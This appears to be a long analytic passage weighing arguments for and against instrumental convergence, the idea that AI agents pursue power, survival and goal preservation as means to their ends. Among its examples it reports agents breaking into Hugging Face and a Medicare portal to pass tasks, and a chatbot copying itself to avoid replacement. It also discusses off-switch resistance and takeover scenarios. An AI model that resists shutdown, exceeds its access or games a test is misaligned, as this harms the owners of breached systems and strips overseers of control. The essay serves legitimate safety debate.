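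Gallow finds two more biases in decisions with several stages. One favours keeping one's current desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between prizes a and b, and can first adopt new desires that would make it choose a. If it keeps its current desires, it will get whichever prize it now prefers, but with the new desires it will get a either way. Even if Sia also cares about whether its desires change, keeping them lets it choose the better of two possible worlds, while changing them leaves only one. If its values for these three worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two-thirds of the time.

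The other bias is towards choices that lead to further choices. Suppose someone offers Sia a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when Sia takes one. The first day's prize has a 10% chance of being the best of the ten, so there is a 90% chance that Sia waits on the first day.

That is a large bias, but keeping more choices open isn't the same as staying alive. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Because playing leads to more possible choices, Sia is more likely to play, other things being equal.

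Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. He concludes that the thesis contains "grains of truth" but is mostly false, and that the biases don't by themselves make catastrophe the default outcome.

### Which goals count as "most"

Gallow's result of an even split between two acts bears less on the thesis because it concerns one-off choices, whereas agents gain resources to be in a better position later. His results about decisions with several stages are more relevant, and there he finds a sizeable bias towards keeping options open.

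His condition that each world's value is independent of the others is also hard to accept, because agents usually value similar worlds alike. Suppose the first prize in the waiting game is a holiday and the other nine are nearly identical pens. Sia prefers either the holiday or a pen, so it waits about half the time instead of 90% of the time.

Independence also makes nearly every goal for which resources matter very unlikely. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible will rank ten worlds by how many paperclips they contain. If the worlds' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, the chance of getting that ranking is 1 in 3,628,800. Almost all of Sia's possible desires follow no such pattern, so she may love a world with 500 paperclips and hate one with 501. An agent with desires like these would unsurprisingly show no general preference for resources, and I doubt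 this tells us much about agents whose goals are simple enough to describe.

A more basic criticism is that "most goals" has no natural meaning. There are infinitely many possible goals, so saying what proportion of them favour power requires a measure, a rule for how much weight each set of goals gets. In Dreamland, weighting all end states equally made shutdown best in a third of cases, but dividing shutdown into ten dormant states made dormancy best in five-sixths. A measure based on how often real training methods produce each goal wouldn't be arbitrary in this way. But nobody can work that out by reasoning about possible goals, and it may be far from an even spread.

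This criticism undermines both the inference from the 2021 theorem to what AI will probably do and the use of Gallow's 90% as a forecast. Gallow could accept that, since he assumed random desires for the sake of argument and thinks the real dangers require "careful empirical work".

### Tarsney's case for power

Tarsney defends part of the thesis and tries to assume as little as possible about the measure. His agent moves through a decision tree to a final outcome, choosing the branch at some points while chance determines it at others. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities are random. Tarsney assumes only that every reordering of the utilities is equally likely, that no range of assignments has zero probability, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the utilities are independent.

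In this framework, an agent's power is the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. Tarsney compares positions in four ways and asks how likely a random agent is to choose the more powerful of two.

| What makes one position more powerful | A random agent's choice |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery the other does, and at least one more | More likely than not to choose it |
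| It extends the other's range of lotteries in every direction | Practically certain to choose it |
| It offers more once we relabel the outcomes | At least as likely to choose it as the other |
| It extends the range in every direction once we relabel the outcomes | More likely than not to choose it |

As an example of the second row, suppose an agent can give any one of three outcomes a probability of 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. Extra computers would let it raise the 60% to 80% and lower the others to 10% each. The agent does better with the computers whether it wants to bring about one outcome or avoid one. If it values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, its expected value is 0.6 without the computers and 0.8 with them, so it would accept up to a 25% chance of ending up with a value of 0 to get them.

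The first two rows don't rely on counting goals, because no goal makes the smaller range better. Dreamland and the dispute over measures therefore don't affect them. The last two rows depend on relabelling, and their results can change if the modeller splits one outcome into ten.

Tarsney argues that survival fits the first row, with a little idealisation. A living agent can choose to do nothing, as a dead one must, so it has every lottery that death would give it and usually more. Information fits too, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money and energy may fit the second row, though he calls this link more tenuous because few resources help with every goal.

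The argument about survival is vulnerable to a point that Gallow makes about a different question. He prefers to describe outcomes in enough detail to include the agent's choice, since real agents may care how something came about. Suppose an AI cares about obeying its operators. "Switched off when they asked" is then a different outcome from "ignored them and did nothing", and an AI that resists can no longer reach the first. At that level of detail, no position offers every outcome that another does. Tarsney acknowledges that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, so few if any fit the first two rows exactly.

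He also proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power could predict which ones random agents tend to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another it can raise any one to a probability of 25%, leaving each of the others at about 8%.

| Agent | Ruling one outcome out | Making one more likely |
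|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome worth 0, the rest worth 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, the rest worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent wants to avoid its one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of its one good outcome. Neither position has more power in a sense that would let us predict an agent's choice without knowing which kind of agent it is.

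The result is more useful for predicting what an agent will do if it could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No expected utility maximiser could be in a better position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney expects most such agents to find it tempting unless they already have very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. He thinks the thesis may be relatively uninformative in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people fall far short of absolute power and seeking power is risky.

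Tarsney concedes several other limits. An agent might dislike seeking power for its own sake, and then nothing is certain, though he suspects that random agents would still tend to seek power. One agent's power also needn't reduce another's. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with any topping the others suggested, every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. Most importantly, he gives no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be random or close to random.

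### Giving up a goal

Bostrom's list includes keeping one's present final goals, the item that Gallow's analysis supports most. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the usual argument that an agent fixed on maximising its utility function will never knowingly alter that function.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. Their argument depends on what instrumental rationality demands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), people display it insofar as they adopt suitable means to their ends. Southan, Ward and Semler point out that an agent that has dropped an end no longer has to take the means to it.

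A critic of the paper explains its argument by simplifying one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and on the second day leaves the wall half finished. She worked towards the goal while she had it, and by the time she stopped, she no longer had it. According to the argument, she was therefore not instrumentally irrational at any time.

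The critic replies that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew that she wouldn't get one without pressing it. The paper anticipates this reply and answers that Marian never fails at a goal that she has at the time of the failure. The critic's argument seems stronger to me, because this kind of irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, and Marian can be irrational in this way before any failure occurs.

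Much of the disagreement is about how an agent judges its future. Suppose a machine makes 10 paperclips a day for ten days, and after the first day it can switch to wanting cakes, which it could make at 20 a day. If it judges all ten days by its present goal, keeping that goal yields 100 paperclips and switching yields 10, so it keeps the goal. If it judges each day by the goal it will have that day, switching scores 10 + 9 × 20, or 190, and keeping the goal scores 100, so it switches. The usual argument for goal preservation assumes the first kind of agent. Southan says that the paper assumes neither kind and claims only that it wouldn't be irrational for AI systems to change their goals, not that they will.

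Southan also accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. Another commenter argued that developers will probably build agents of the first kind, because people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for useful AI systems that aren't. Southan found this plausible, but replied that it is a different argument that relies on assumptions about the AI systems people will build, whereas Bostrom meant his thesis to cover even a completely alien mind.

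Nate Sharadin questions what "useful" means. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. On one kind of account, something promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to come about, but whether it does so depends on the alternative. A second computer may give a program a better chance of finishing its task than doing nothing would, but a worse chance than getting on with the task. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and argues that neither kind supports the dangerous version of the thesis.

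### What is left standing

The usefulness claim largely withstands the critiques, provided it concerns things that add to what an agent can do without taking anything away. Gallow finds it plausible for some items on Bostrom's list, and Southan accepts it for goal preservation.

The claim that agents will pursue power because it is useful holds under some conditions. An agent that maximises expected utility and judges the future by its present goals will generally take extra power if it gives up nothing to get it, and will sometimes run risks for it. When gaining power involves a sacrifice or a risk, predicting what the agent will do requires knowing roughly what it wants and what it could lose by trying. People often know something about this. Even without surveying all possible goals, a company that trains an agent to put finishing long tasks above almost everything else has reason to expect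 it to pursue whatever helps.

These arguments neither establish nor refute the catastrophic pursuit claim. Tarsney notes that Gallow and Thorstad mainly find a lack of support for the idea that agents will seek power by default, and don't offer a comprehensive case that agents won't. He adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". Whether the chance is close to 50% depends on what training produces.

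## Public sceptics and the version of the claim they attack

Philosophers such as Thorstad and Gallow examine the inference from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Sceptics who write for a wider public often attack different claims, such as that clever machines must want to dominate or that AI will inevitably destroy humanity. They can be right about those claims without refuting the hedged thesis. Bostrom claimed only that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue a few instrumental goals, and Omohundro excluded cases where somebody counteracts the drives he described.

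### Dominance without a drive for it

In 2019 Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator* for Scientific American. They argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct behind that drive, and intelligence doesn't produce the drive "any more than horns do".

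Sceptics who argue that intelligence does not bring ambition with it have a good argument against Terminator-style scenarios, but neither Omohundro nor Bostrom thought that it did. Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged because it can't win games while it is off. His word "drive" probably encouraged the confusion, as Bostrom feared it would.

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the argument that followed. One commenter, Elliot Olds, pointed out that the people who worry about this see survival and power as means to almost any goal. He wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown "unless we do something special to counteract this". The "unless" clause keeps Omohundro's condition, which many longer retellings omit.

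Stuart Russell then described his toy Markov decision process, in which the agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a "human" might switch the agent off, and a button switches off the human. Russell said the agent will necessarily press the button, however small the chance of being switched off, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct or a desire for power.

The claim that the agent will press the button "however small" the chance of being switched off holds only if pressing it has no downside for the agent. Suppose the coffee is worth 1, there is a 5% chance that the human switches the agent off on the way, and pressing the button delays the coffee by one step at a discount factor of 0.9. Going straight for the coffee is worth 0.95 and pressing the button first is worth 0.9, so the agent doesn't press it. It would press the button only if the chance of being switched off were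 above 10%.

Zador made a similar objection in words. He argued that a robot that kills people risks retaliation, perhaps from other robots built to protect people, so killing will rarely be the best plan. If the robot were so powerful that retaliation posed no threat, it could just as well put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that killing was optimal in the model as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can ever switch off is also something to avoid. Zador's objection therefore weakens the prediction that the robot will kill much more than the prediction that it will protect its switch.

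LeCun and Zador had argued from the absence of a built-in drive, so Russell's one example of an agent that defends itself without such a drive is enough to show a gap in their argument. But Russell had also made a broader claim that one example cannot support. In a Vanity Fair interview that LeCun quoted in the thread, Russell said that a machine given "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve its own existence. A machine whose goal is to be switched off has no such reason. LeCun was answering a claim that Russell had made, though it was stronger than Bostrom's.

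### Would anyone leave out the brakes?

LeCun replied that he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well. He thought it would matter only in "a fantasy world" where people could design superintelligent machines but were foolish enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He gave five reasons for not worrying.

| LeCun's reason | The claim it bears on |
|---|---|
| Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to preserve itself | Usefulness, for goals that come to an end |
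| Only very stupid designers would omit safeguards from an open-ended objective | Pursuit, by way of Omohundro's own exception |
| Designers can add new terms to the objective when bad behaviour appears | Pursuit, if the machine accepts the change |
| Machines are physically vulnerable, and even a virus can kill something far more intelligent | Catastrophe |
| A machine built only to stop the first one would always beat it, given similar computing power | Catastrophe |

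LeCun's first reason holds for tasks that end. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with every shutdown request that came after it had submitted its answers, as LeCun would have expected. But the reason doesn't cover a robot with a standing order to keep an office supplied with coffee, because that task never ends. The third reason assumes that people can change the objective when they want to. Omohundro had argued that an agent would resist that change, and LeCun answered that engineers can physically modify a machine's firmware.

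None of the five contradicts the hedged thesis. LeCun came closest later in the thread, when he wrote that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives. Otherwise, he argued, non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate one another. If he was right, agents might see that power is useful and still seldom pursue it. But an orangutan that lives mostly alone may have little to gain from dominating others, and Bostrom's thesis allows for such situations.

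LeCun and Russell mostly disagreed about whether people will install the right safeguards. LeCun compared the worry to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, and asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave the brakes out. He also mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that Facebook's engineers weren't stupid, and they had still put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people. LeCun found the episode unremarkable because the company had noticed the side effects and corrected them.

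Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. Even if everyone accepted that number, this would be a large disagreement about policy, because a 0.1% chance of losing eight billion people is, on average, a loss of eight million. Bengio also worried that as systems grow more powerful, there will be less time to notice and correct a mistake, which directly challenges LeCun's Facebook example.

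Turner, who was working on the power-seeking theorems, wrote in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that the thread might disorient a newcomer because "confusion hangs thick in the air". He thought the two sides should have been discussing how likely it is that power-seeking is optimal, or that an agent learns it.

Some of LeCun's case is also out of date. He wrote in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could devise new strategies to pursue its objective in the real world. That was a fair description then, but it doesn't describe the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had weakened its usual safeguards for that evaluation, which gives one answer to the question about brakes, that a company may take some of them off for a test. LeCun could fairly reply that break-ins could become far rarer once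 OpenAI put the public product's instructions and software back, so the safeguards seem to help a lot when they are in place.

### Pinker and the will to power

The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar case since 2018. In *We're told to fear robots*, published in Popular Science, he traced the fear of a robot uprising to a muddled idea of intelligence, partly based on "a Nietzschean will to power". Like LeCun and Zador, he objects to the view that intelligence brings a lust for power. An agent can want computers without such a lust, simply because they would help it finish a proof.

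Pinker also complains that the people he calls doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that increases from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. This bears on the catastrophic pursuit claim, because an agent with serious gaps in its knowledge is less likely to succeed in taking over and has less reason to try. It has little bearing on whether extra resources would be useful, since an agent that has to run experiments needs laboratories.

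The writer Scott Alexander, who had challenged Pinker to a public debate, replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). He argues that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He recalls that in 2023 Pinker pointed to chatbots that couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. Alexander makes the stronger case, but it is about ability, and a reader who accepts all of it still needs a separate reason to think that a more intelligent system would seek power.

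*An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) lists scenarios that Pinker calls preposterous, starting with an AI that makes paperclips out of human bodies. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) criticises a newer scenario from the forecast "AI 2027", which Alexander co-wrote. In one of the forecast's two endings, an AI fills the prairies with factories and solar panels, finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment" and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons in mid-2030.

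In this scenario the AI kills people because they are in its way, which is instrumental reasoning. But a story that specifies the year, the weapon and the drones that hunt down survivors is bound to be improbable. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Even someone who agreed with him should give this particular ending a far smaller chance, because it is one of very many ways AI could wipe out humanity. Showing that the details are far-fetched is therefore weak evidence against his overall estimate, and weaker still against Bostrom's thesis, which contains no dates or weapons.

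The philosopher Maarten Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* comes closer to the thesis. It distinguishes two things that people call goals: the fixed drives of evolved creatures, which are tied to a sense of self, and the programmed targets of digital systems, which are "myopic, narrow, circumscribed". Shortsightedness would protect against the behaviour the thesis predicts, because an agent that cares only about its next move has no reason to care whether it is running tomorrow. Narrowness would not, since the chess robot's goal is about as narrow as a goal can be. Whether AI systems are shortsighted depends on how people train them, and companies increasingly train agents for long tasks.

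### Amodei on inevitability

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, knows the argument. In his 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", he describes misaligned power-seeking as the intellectual basis of predictions that AI will inevitably destroy humanity. He objects that these predictions mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often clean-sounding stories about AI behaviour turn out to be wrong.

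He is attacking claims of inevitability and proof. Bostrom made neither claim, and the 2021 paper on the power-seeking theorems states that it does not prove anything about superintelligent agents. Yudkowsky is a more likely target, though even he called human extinction the most likely result under anything like current conditions. The description best fits careless retellings.

Amodei's next point also applies to the hedged thesis. He says the usual argument assumes, without saying so, that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's research has found models to be far more psychologically complex. If so, the inference from "this would be useful" to "the model will go after it" is weaker for real systems than for a chess robot. Amodei still accepts what he calls a "more moderate and more robust version" of the worry, in which training could produce a model that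 seeks power.

Some readers on LessWrong thought he had answered the weaker argument. One replied that the usefulness of power is a fact about the world, seen in markets, biology and computer security, and that weak systems that don't seek power can't refute a claim about powerful ones. On this view, an AI that never develops power-seeking won't be powerful enough for what people want from it. If somebody did build a capable system without the tendency, somebody else could build a stronger one with it.

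Another commenter defended Amodei with the example of a programming agent. Such an agent might understand that controlling the world would slightly raise its chances of finishing some software. It could still respond to every request by thinking about code, because training had shaped it to write code rather than to maximise the probability that the software gets written. A person can likewise find an argument for seizing power logically sound and not be moved by it.

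The two commenters disagreed about what powerful minds have to be like. The Moon landing supports the first commenter's view, because people achieved it by reasoning backwards from a goal. Experts in established fields are closer to the second commenter's view, since they mostly do what long practice has taught them. The first commenter's claim about usefulness is well supported, but the claim that useful ability requires power-seeking is too strong. As Alexander notes, an internal OpenAI model recently solved Navier-Stokes, a problem about the flow of fluids, without taking over anything. The point about a rival's stronger system may be right, but it is a prediction about what people will choose to build.

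Amodei wrote before the summer of 2026, so his remark that practice had diverged from the simple theory can't settle the matter now. The agents in July partly fit both accounts. Their attack on Hugging Face was mostly a means to passing a test, as the simple theory would predict, but the sacrifices and refusals among them look more like the complexity that Amodei described.

### Counting goals and defining terms

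In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised the counting argument for expecting AI systems that fake good behaviour, and Turner took up their criticism. Their example of a network that learns addition also undermines any forecast based on the 2021 theorem's count of reward functions. It does not affect the usefulness claim, which is about what would help an agent and does not depend on which agents training produces.

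A defender can reply that Belrose and Pope have refuted only a crude kind of counting. A network learns to add because one compact rule fits all its examples, and training finds compact rules more easily than long lists of exceptions. "Do whatever gets the task done" is also a compact rule. If training favours it, dangerous goals could be likely even though counting every possible function wrongly predicts that networks won't learn to add. This reply is reasonable, but a defender who makes it can no longer treat a large majority of possible goals as evidence in itself, and needs to find out which rules training favours.

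Arepo, writing in October 2026, attacks the concept of instrumental convergence itself. Arepo complains that its definitions are murky and also classes it with sweeping predictions made before there was any data, which Arepo says have a very low success rate. Even on the most favourable reading, Arepo thinks, the concept has predicted AI behaviour much less well than a good general model should. Yet forecasts of AI takeover still rely heavily on it as an unstated assumption.

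Arepo sets out to refute a version of the claim in which, roughly, an AI has to optimise to achieve its goals reliably, and the best state of the world for an arbitrary agent is unlikely to leave humans in control. That is close to the catastrophic pursuit claim. Some people do believe it, and Arepo is right that it is a strong conclusion to base on an informal argument. Bostrom's definition is more modest, because it only requires an agent to be likely to pursue things that raise its chances of achieving its goals, not to reach the best possible state of the world.

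The poor record of armchair predictions is also relevant to the modest version, because Omohundro and Bostrom were making armchair predictions too. But that record only provides a starting probability, which should change with new evidence. Suppose one such prediction in twenty comes true, and that an incident like July's is five times as likely if this one is true. The odds then rise from 1 to 19 to 5 to 19, a probability of about 21%. The prediction would still probably be false, but there would be good reason to take it more seriously than before.

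Arepo admits to not being an expert and calls the essay a work in progress. Arepo recommends replacing the concept with a more grounded framework, and warns that scenarios built on instrumental convergence may lead the effective altruism movement to misdirect its efforts or even encourage warlike and nationalistic feeling. Those are reasons to check how much a forecast relies on the idea, but they have no bearing on whether a particular agent will try to stay switched on.

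### When a refutation claims too much

Sceptics can also overstate their refutations. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* describes instrumental convergence as the fear that intelligent machines will "inevitably" develop a drive for self-preservation, and rejects it as a false analogy with living things. It concludes that "properly designed" AI systems "need not" develop ambitions for survival, which Omohundro could have agreed with. The headline drops the qualifier and makes the claim about real AI systems in general.

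HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is an odd choice for this argument. HAL says it is afraid, but it also says the mission is too important for the astronauts to jeopardise. That is an instrumental reason, and it would apply equally to a machine that felt no fear.

Amanda Gefter's April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine on scary stories about AI makes a subtler version of the mistake. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had told an audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server when it learned that a different version would replace it, and concluded that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". Gefter went back to the transcripts from Apollo Research and found that the testers had instructed the chatbot to advance renewable energy and had added that nothing else mattered. She wrote that the chatbot didn't care about being shut down and that "a human told it to care".

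Gefter is right that Hinton left out the instruction, and the instruction undermines any claim that the chatbot valued its own survival. But the human told the chatbot to care about renewable energy and did not mention survival. When a system is given a goal like that and then copies itself to avoid replacement, it is a textbook illustration of instrumental convergence. The instruction also included the words "nothing else matters", which limits what the test can show about systems with more ordinary instructions.

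A different kind of overstatement appeared after the incidents of mid-2026. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) discusses a case in which one of OpenAI's agents broke into a Medicare portal. Korman takes the break-in as evidence that AI is dangerous in mundane ways, and argues that AI companies add to the danger by fixating on a coming "machine god". Better security is surely part of the remedy, but a danger can be both mundane and instrumental. If an agent breaks into a system because the access would help with its task, the break-in is a security failure and also the behaviour that Omohundro predicted.

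Shermer (2026) likewise asks whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power, on the page for *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, a podcast interview with Pinker. Even if the answer is firmly no, an agent without that desire might still seek power as a means. Completely refuting instrumental convergence would not remove the risk either, because training could, as Taylor describes, leave a model with a habit of seeking power that serves no further purpose.

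### A case that doesn't use the theorems

People who expect disaster can also say that their case never rested on the mathematics. Omohundro and Bostrom made theirs years before the 2021 theorem. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) is an introduction to the subject that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares helped write for MIRI, the institute where both work. It sums up the case in five points, none of which is a theorem about reward functions. They are that AI won't stop at human ability, that superintelligent AI is very likely to be goal-oriented, that it is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, that this would be lethally dangerous, and that sufficiently aggressive policy could avert the catastrophe.

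Yudkowsky's informal argument behind the fourth point is that some plans for getting more paperclips would work better if they removed the people who might interfere, whatever machine does the planning. Any sufficiently strong search for effective plans will therefore find them. Turner objects that training produces an agent that then picks the plans, so they aren't picked at random. An agent that cares about people can notice that a plan involves removing them and discard it.

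Yudkowsky replies that training corrects an agent's false beliefs, because they lead to bad predictions, but may leave a wrong goal in place, because an agent can have one and still behave perfectly in every test. This is a serious argument, and it doesn't depend on counting or on optimal policies. But it does need a premise about how goals form in training, and "very likely" is a strong estimate to base on such a premise.

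Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reviewed how their book had aged a year after it appeared and prominently discussed that summer's incidents. Those incidents support the claim that agents pursue things useful for their goals, but they are much weaker support for the claim that a superintelligence would have lethal goals, because the agents were trying to get a passing score.

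A critic of this case has to dispute its premises, and some do. Joe Carlsmith, who in 2022 set out his own argument for taking power-seeking seriously, addresses one of the book's central arguments in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He contends that an AI with thoroughly alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If he is right, MIRI's third point could be true and its fourth false, even if power is as useful as Bostrom thought.
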